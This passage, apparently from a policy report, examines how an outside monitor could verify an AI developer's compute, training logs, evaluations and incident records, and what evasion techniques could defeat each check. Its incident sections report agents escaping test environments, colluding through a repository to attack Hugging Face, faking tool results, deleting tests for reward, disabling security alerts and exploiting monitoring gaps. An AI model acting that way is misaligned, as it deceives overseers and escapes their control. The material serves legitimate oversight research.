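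The monitor also has to agree with the developer on what counts as an operation. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the hardware performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ in all. A monitor that counted operations on the hardware would then find 4 × 10²⁵ more than the formula predicts, even though there was no hidden run.

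The monitor needs a source for accelerator-hours that the developer doesn't control. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) warns that utilisation counters and on-chip clocks run on hardware the operator controls. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on each server's power supply, with seals and cameras to guard against tampering. They also note that the industry bills by the accelerator-hour, so where the developer rents its machines, a monitor could compare the ledger with invoices. These checks don't cover data centers the monitor doesn't know about. To look for those, it would have to go through purchase orders, leases and cloud contracts.

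A data center's power use can also show what kind of work it is doing. During a large training run, the accelerators calculate, then exchange results, about once a second. They use more power while calculating, so the whole site's consumption rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

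An operator can obscure the rhythm by varying how much work it does in each step. The most effective version of this technique hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detection method still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small experiment, the technique also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%. With that increase, the hidden model of 540 billion parameters would need about 48 million accelerator-hours, more than the 25 million that are unexplained.

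These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they measured the overhead of hiding training on a model of only 30 million parameters. Their meter also detects a repeating schedule, which work other than training can produce. It would be of limited use on the invented cluster, where the developer openly trains on 69 of the 90 days and the meter would be expected to find that schedule. It would be more useful at a second site that the developer says only serves customers.

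Whoever sets up such a meter has to watch the developer during setup. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a GPU, a common type of accelerator, during permitted work and built a detector for anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even with five kinds of disguise. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the baseline recording, the detector could miss later training without any sign of trouble.

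### Checking that the records are genuine

A developer could fabricate all of these records after the fact. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking them by repeating selected segments of the training. The paper calls it unworkable to repeat the whole run and see whether the same model comes out, partly because this would take as much computing as the original. The idea of repeating segments came from "proof of learning", a method for settling who trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method.

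Choi and colleagues worked out a fuller version that resists the attacks known at the time. The developer hands over the settings, the code, the data in order and the checkpoints. The monitor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that the log lists for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences in how hardware does arithmetic mean that the two will never match exactly, so the monitor calculates a relative error:

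error = (distance between the re-run weights and the logged weights) ÷ (average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment)

An error above an agreed tolerance means that the logged segment probably did not happen as described.

Suppose the invented log has 1,000 equal segments. Repeating one takes about 83,000 accelerator-hours, which is 100 minutes on the developer's whole cluster or three and a half days on 1,000 accelerators. How many the monitor must repeat depends on how much the developer falsified:

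| Falsified segments | Random segments to repeat for a 95% chance of hitting one | Share of the run's computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 29 | 3% |
| 10 of 1,000 | About 260 | 26% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Random checks will therefore usually expose a made-up history but miss a single altered segment. Choi and colleagues added a test that uses less compute and covers every segment. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage then fades, so each checkpoint should predict the data listed just before it unusually well. Testing 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, or 1.1 million accelerator-hours for the hypothetical run. On GPT-2, a small language model, the test exposed logs that joined two different runs together, contained made-up checkpoints or listed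 data that the model had not trained on.

The memory test doesn't detect secret additions, because the monitor can't test for text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment, the test found nothing, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating that segment's training confirmed the problem. They acknowledge that all of their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the weights. This is a serious gap for a safety monitor, because someone could use either method to plant a backdoor.

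Choi and colleagues also had to rule out a false training history that ends in the right weights. In the crudest case, a developer could claim that the finished model was the random starting point. Their protocol calculates the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, which makes it very hard to construct a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. But the developer has to set this up before training begins.

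More recent systems gather evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, signs it and links it to the previous entry, so that a later change to one entry breaks the chain. The system also replays a random sample of updates. With 1% of updates replayed, it almost always detected data changes large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack, including the additions that the memory test missed.

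Liu and Sharma tested this on models of up to 2 billion parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the invented model. Training took up to 19% longer. If that held at the larger size, the 69-day run would take up to 13 days longer, and a developer would object. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the entries on the developer's own machines. This may be reasonable in academic research, which Liu and Sharma mainly had in mind, but it is harder to accept for a frontier developer, which may have a lot to hide and engineers capable of tampering with the program.

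Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. At 2 terabytes each, 1,000 checkpoints of the invented model take up 2 petabytes, and the additional data needed to resume training would increase that. *OVIG* (2026) lets the parties choose how often to save the evidence. Saving it less often reduces storage but makes the checks less precise. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to a set of checkpoints by publishing their combined hash. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the trainer deletes the rest. This works well for confirming that a run took place, but a monitor investigating an incident two months later might need one of the deleted checkpoints, so it should insist that the trainer keep more of them.

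Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could in principle let the monitor check a training run without seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every step of training from proofs of a single property, such as a checkpoint's score on inputs the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the single-property approach to language models. Such a proof can confirm a score, but it doesn't reveal what the developer rewarded during training. According to Liu and Sharma, proving every step is usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes less than a second per update, but for a model with only 10 million parameters.

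A monitor will often arrive in the middle of a run, after something has gone wrong, and find that the developer made none of these preparations. To check the part of the run before it arrived, the monitor can only re-run segments between surviving checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, settings and data, if it is done in a data center that both sides trust. From its first day, the monitor can also require the developer to send it a hash of each day's log. A hash is a few dozen bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the model, but it prevents the developer from rewriting the log later without being detected. The developer could still enter false information on the day itself.

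Checking one log cannot show that another is missing, so the monitor has to go back to the compute ledger and ask for a log for every large block of hours recorded there.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which can be used to state how much of this work an auditor has done. The dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and those for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

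| Level | Access to records | What could still escape the auditor | When achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of queries to several checkpoints, and the company's written statements about training | Undeclared runs and any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access, with samples of logs, compute allocation records and staff interviews | Undeclared runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
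| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access, detailed logs, and compute accounting backed by cryptographic evidence | Deception that compromises the monitoring systems, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs on all systems, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | New methods of evasion and chips compromised before delivery | Possibly late 2027 |

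An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. That is expensive for an audit but small compared with the cost of the hypothetical training run, whose 83 million accelerator-hours would cost $167 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

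For a monitor, the important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor sees the company's account of how it allocated its compute and assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. This is enough to catch carelessness, such as a skipped safety test or an omitted result, but checking that no undeclared large run exists requires the compute accounting of AAL-3.

A court could give a monitor AAL-3's authority to examine anything, but not the technology that level also requires. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both on-chip checks and external sensors until research makes substantial progress. A monitor appointed now would therefore have to describe its finding on undeclared runs as AAL-2 at best, even if the developer had opened every record. It would have to rely more on employees, since a large secret run is hard to carry out without many of them knowing.

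### Why reinforcement learning needs different evidence

Compute ledgers suit pre-training, where a larger total usually means a more capable model. The total is much less informative about reinforcement learning. Suppose the invented developer trains its model on 20 million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, or 4 × 10¹¹ tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six more, so this stage needs

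8 × (1 × 10¹²) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than 3% of the pre-training total. At the same efficiency it would take 2.2 million accelerator-hours, though the real figure would be higher because accelerators are less efficient at generating text than at training. Several such runs could fit within the unexplained 25 million hours. The ledger entry would also look the same whether the scorer rewarded the model for honest repairs or for deleting tests. METR, an evaluator that has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, could learn much more from the reward code and rollouts than from the size of the run.

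The monitor would start by reading the scorer, where a loophole like the one for deleted tests may be visible in a few lines of code. It could then search the rollouts for attempts that exploited the loophole.

Counting such cases doesn't show how much they influenced the model. In one common training method, the program makes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by deleting the test, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The cheating attempt gets a weight of

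(1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33 ≈ 2.6.

If half the group had passed, the same attempt would have had a weight of only 1. Cheating on tasks that the model can't do honestly therefore gets the strongest reinforcement, so the monitor needs to know which rollouts belonged to the same group.

Searching can find only cheats that somebody has thought of. Finding others requires reading rollouts, and people can't read many. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, even if 3,000 rollouts were clean, there could still be 20,000 cheating attempts among the 20 million. A smaller AI model could read them all. One with 100 billion parameters would need about 56,000 accelerator-hours, less than a thousandth of what pre-training took. The monitor would then have to find out how often that model misses a cheat, and should avoid using a model from the developer being monitored.

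The developer could also have faked the rollouts. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data as it trains and the developer can't fix the data in advance. A monitor can still run the declared reward code on the stored rollouts and check whether the rewards match the log. This needs no accelerators if the scorer is an ordinary program. If the scorer is an AI model, the monitor needs the exact version that did the scoring to reproduce the rewards.

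A dishonest developer might also edit the rollouts to hide the deleted tests. The monitor could check for this by loading the checkpoint that supposedly wrote a rollout and calculating how likely it was to produce each token. Passages written by someone else would tend to have low probabilities. Checking every rollout would take a quarter as many operations as the original training stage, so the monitor would check a sample. None of the studies described here has tried this against a developer that doctors its records, and a careful forger could have the same checkpoint write the replacement text.

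Environments connected to the internet are the hardest to check because the websites may have changed by the time the monitor looks. A rollout also contains only what the model wrote and what its tools sent back. If a command reached an outside system but the tool returned an error, the rollout may not show that the command got through. The monitor would need the network's traffic records to find out.

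## Internal evaluation results and incident records

A developer tests its own model far more often than any outsider can, and its staff see the model misbehave long before customers do. Two of the claims behind a release are that the reported results include the bad ones and that no known serious incident remains without an explanation or a remedy. Both depend on what the staff recorded. A monitor can repeat some of the tests but not the incidents, and repeating a test doesn't show what the developer saw the first time.

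### Published results, shared results and the complete list

Developers publish some test results, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Under a confidentiality agreement, they may show a reviewer more, such as unpublished scores or transcripts. In both cases the developer chooses what to show, so the monitor needs the complete list of tests staff ran on the model, including those they repeated, abandoned or decided were faulty.

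Suppose that staff at the invented developer try to get their model to break into a test server, and that each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If the monitor sees all ten attempts and the ability never appears, it has some evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that shows it in about 20% of attempts would produce such a record only 11% of the time. If the monitor sees only one such attempt, picked by the developer from the ten, it has almost no evidence, because the developer would almost certainly have one to show even if the model had the ability.

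| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one clean attempt in ten | Chance that all ten are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 11% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 65% | Practically zero |

Even if a model succeeds nine times out of ten, the developer would have a clean attempt to show in about two cases out of three.

Honest staff can also make this kind of selection. Test software often breaks, and staff repair it and rerun the test. If they look for bugs after alarming scores but not after reassuring ones, the final results will be too reassuring, even if every repair fixed a real bug. Staff also choose the prompts, the tools and the time limit, and a hundred attempts with a poor setup may be less informative than five with a good one.

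Each entry in the list should therefore give the date, the fingerprint of the checkpoint, the setup, the number of attempts and all the results, with a reason for any test that staff dropped. It would help if the developer wrote down its planned tests in advance and sent the monitor a hash of the plan, because a planned test without a result is easy to notice.

Unplanned tests are harder to find. The compute ledger, which can expose a large undeclared training run, is too coarse for this. If staff gave the invented model 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the test would need

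2 × (1 × 10¹²) × (1 × 10⁸) = 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 140 accelerator-hours, or roughly a millionth of the 108 million available in a quarter. Even if generating text were ten times less efficient than training, nobody would notice the test in the total. The monitor would have to either look at individual jobs, or draw random transcripts from the model's stored activity, pick out those that look like tests and ask the developer which entry each belongs to.

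### What four developers showed METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside review of unpublished results so far, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit, assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at the point of release.

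Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also privately reported incidents and stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could test the models itself but had to take that statement about training largely on trust, whereas a monitor with access to the reward code could check it.

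METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months.

METR's evidence on motive came mostly from what agents had actually done. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, though METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to benchmarks meant to measure such tendencies. A company that supplied every test score but withheld its incident records would therefore leave out much of what METR found useful.

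The companies could not veto METR's industry-wide report, but they could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It also says that its need to keep good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

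Participants could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. This creates the same problem as the ten attempts, because a company that expected a bad finding could have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it took part. The terms did not prevent criticism, since the published conclusions were unflattering. But they would be unsuitable for a monitor, which has to be able to report that a company stopped cooperating.

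Timing would also be a problem. METR's assessment window closed in mid-March and the report came out in May, when the hypothetical ten-week training run would have been nearly over.

### What unredacted access changed in METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and has let METR read the unredacted versions. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In at least four, METR agreed that the risk in question was low but criticized parts of the argument.

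METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received the full report, an internal critique of it, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR also interviewed employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

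METR also had Anthropic fill in an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions the review would depend on. A monitor could do the same with little effort. A specific written statement is easier to prove false than a general assurance that testing was thorough.

METR relied on the redacted material to agree that the assessment of Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. The exchange with Anthropic also changed the report. An earlier version of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this.

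METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that reading the five redacted passages had no large influence on its conclusions. The answers to METR's more than two dozen questions had more effect, leading METR to drop one objection and soften others.

One of the softened objections concerned an automated scan of training environments for rewards that might encourage power-seeking. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. The report omitted the 4% figure, which is small but belongs in a complete test list.

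Other answers made METR more cautious. Anthropic disclosed that it had found faults in its test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score implied, which was mildly reassuring. But METR now thought it more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

METR's main disagreements were about evidence that Anthropic did not have. Opus 4.6 might have recognized that the artificial tests were tests, and the main evidence for an upper limit on its abilities was a small survey of employees. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A monitor judging a model before release would not have that evidence.

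Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support the conclusion, even with the changes Anthropic planned.

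"Unredacted access" can also mean very different things. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. They could find weak arguments in the report, but they could not discover a test that it omitted.

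According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data to review the section of its Risk Report on automated R&D. METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and it interviewed the people who build them. It was assessing whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold, and it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time they do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

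This disagreement bore more directly on a decision than any other METR had with Anthropic, and it came from the review with the deepest access. Access may not be the only reason, because the models had also become much more capable since the earlier reviews.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one of them, which it calls Model 2.

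According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of internal models ruled out the more comfortable explanation that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued this. Ruling it out was the main effect of the internal scores, since they raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty. A complete test list therefore has to cover every model the developer has trained, including any it does not plan to sell.

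Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### Incident records and METR's proposal for investigating them

An incident record should describe what the model did, which checkpoint was running, what instructions and permissions it had, who noticed and when, and what the developer changed afterwards. The developer usually decides which events to record, so one company may log every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction while another logs only the successful ones.

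A simple count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose one company catches 60% of its incidents and records 30, while another catches 10% and records 10. The first has had about 50 incidents and the second about 100, but the second looks three times safer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover them up. The total shows that such incidents happen at several developers, but not how often.

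To estimate the true number of incidents, the monitor would have to measure how many the oversight system misses, for example by staging incidents and checking which ones the system catches. METR employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities in both.

In July 2026, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deep investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review. The Decoder describes two groups of questions. The first is about the behavior itself:

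- which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards;
- how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive people;
- whether several copies of a model worked together;
- whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The second group of questions is about causes. Investigators would ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had encouraged the behavior, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

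### What investigators received after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI gave outsiders a chance to try this almost immediately. In early July it had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through an internal software repository. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

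Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The table compares their access with what METR had proposed.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol was available. HPIM was not, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| Complete transcripts or environments, to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board |
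| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For a deeper study, remove parts of the training data and measure the effect | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, and everything after July 13, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

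A monitor would need the omitted answers most, because a precise account of what happened on July 11 is little help in predicting whether the next training run will produce a model that does it again. The missing model, HPIM, was just as serious a gap, because without it nobody could change the instructions and see whether the behavior went away. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to HPIM either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but a court could order a developer to preserve such a model and allow experiments on it under tight restrictions.

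The material the investigators received was still valuable. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's early statements, reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method. If that is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive for the attack.

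### Checking whether an incident record is complete

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can help reconstruct an attack, but it can't show what share of the agents took part. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. It had selected these with a simple search for the message board's address, and some were also in the first set.

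Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the new set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

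This is a good method because it uses one record to find gaps in another. A monitor could check a test list the same way, by tracing random transcripts back to it. But the method works only if the two records are reasonably independent, and here the agents had been interfering with both.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool results that agents had faked. An agent would appear to run one command while a hidden program returned the output of another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to notice. The agents also had administrator rights on the system behind the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule this out.

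Incident records at an AI developer need protection from the model as well as the staff. The developer should immediately copy them to a system that no agent can write to, and ideally send the monitor a hash at the same time. In October 2026, METR argued more generally that developers should treat the tools for observing their agents as security-critical infrastructure.

The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credits for this work. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

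Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. They add that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

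A monitor should have more time and a wider choice of models. It could give the same transcripts to models from two developers and read the passages where the models disagree. It should also check a random sample by hand, because two models can make the same mistake. If it compared 100 random summaries with the original transcripts and found no serious errors, up to 3% of the summaries could still have one, by the same formula as for clean trials.

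### Judging the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This information is not enough to judge the decision.

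A monitor still has work to do when a developer decides against a release. The test results could cast doubt on a model already on sale, and the shelved model can still do harm inside the company. The developer may also propose a repaired version a few weeks later, and the monitor would then need to know what was wrong with the original.

The monitor would start with the complete list of tests of whether the model stays within its scope, including the instructions the model received in each. Instructions can make a large difference to the results, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A failure under clear instructions is a stronger reason to keep the model off the market than a failure under vague ones, which might call for better instructions.

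The monitor would also need results from the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already begun to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model acts outside its scope in 3% of runs and the old one in 1%. With 100 runs of each, the expected result is three failures against one, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each, it is 30 against 10, a difference of more than three times its standard error. If the two rates were about the same, the monitor would have to ask why only one model was fit for sale.

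To judge whether OpenAI applied a consistent standard, the monitor would need the release criteria and proof that they existed before the results came in. It would also need the internal discussion of the decision, as far as legal privilege allows. Otherwise it could not tell whether OpenAI shelved the model because it failed a test or for another reason, such as cost.

Incident records would show whether the model had also exceeded its scope during real work inside OpenAI. If it had done so only in tests, the tests might be unrealistic. It would be a more serious problem if the model had done so in real work and the tests had never caught it. The monitor might then be able to tell from the training log and the rollouts whether the rewards had encouraged the behavior.

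The monitor should also find out what happened to the checkpoint. It might still be running on internal tasks or generating training data for the next model. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether HPIM would eventually have influenced OpenAI's products in this way. To check, a monitor would need the checkpoint's history and lists of the training data for later models.

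The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026 would have trouble getting all of this. According to Mother Jones, Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also said METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. None of the terms Mother Jones describes would let an evaluator demand the full file on a shelved model.

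If OpenAI later proposed to release a repaired version, the monitor should repeat the tests that the original failed and add new ones that the repair team has not seen. The team would have used the old tests to check its progress, so passing them would be weaker evidence than a pass would have been the first time.

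## Code, internal tools, staff and research communications

A monitor can only ask for a file if it knows the file exists. Employees often learn of one by accident, when a colleague mentions it or it turns up in a search for something else. Employee-level access would let an outsider learn things the same way. This means access like that of a staff researcher working on the same question. It has four main parts: reading code and internal documents, using the company's tools and monitoring dashboards, talking to staff, and reading the messages in which researchers discuss their work.

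The words "working on the same question" specify which employee the monitor is compared to. Without them, a promise of "employee-like access" would mean little, because a salesperson and a training engineer at the same company see very different things. The comparison also limits what the monitor can see. On Slack, the messaging program that OpenAI's staff use, an ordinary employee can search the open channels but can't read a private exchange between two executives. A monitor that needs those exchanges needs more than employee-level access, and its order would have to grant that access explicitly.

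### What each kind of access adds

Documents describe what a team meant to build, which may differ from what the code does. A developer may believe that its oversight system covers every agent in the company when an old exception in the code leaves some of them out. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get round security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions.

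OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, so a company can give access to its code without letting the code leave the site. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A monitor could check by reading the changed code and repeating the attack. It would also need to return regularly. The three-week review covered only the version of the system in place by 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during those weeks.

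Working inside a company can also show that a flaw is less serious than it looks. In the earlier exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors had not been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Current models do that kind of thinking in their chain of thought, where a monitoring system can read it, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for them.

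Internal tools let a monitor see what the decision-makers saw. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks warning flags for misaligned behavior across the steps of a reinforcement-learning run, and that these flags inform decisions to continue, modify or pause it. A monitor judging those decisions should have access to the same tools and needs to know how they work. If flags fall from 40 to 10 per 10,000 rollouts, the model may have improved, or somebody may have raised the threshold for a flag. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A monitor who saw only a dashboard could mistake the missing alerts for a lack of incidents.

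Some of the tools run experiments. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the model's tasks and surroundings and watch what it does. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A monitor that could direct these agents would not have to build its own, and it could investigate questions the developer had not thought of or preferred to avoid.

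Interviews are useful mainly because staff know what is missing from the records. An engineer can explain that a test in the official list never worked properly, or that the team stopped trusting a dashboard in March. Testimony can also reveal that a decision was made. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site that follows OpenAI's restructuring, it emerged only through a trial involving Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's Safety and Security Committee had used its power over releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that requests for more data had caused other delays. The public still doesn't know when or why. A monitor that learned this much in an interview would know which documents to request.

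Staff also need a way to talk without their managers finding out. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that the investigation preceding Altman's return to OpenAI's board in 2024 gave employees no way to share information with the investigators confidentially.

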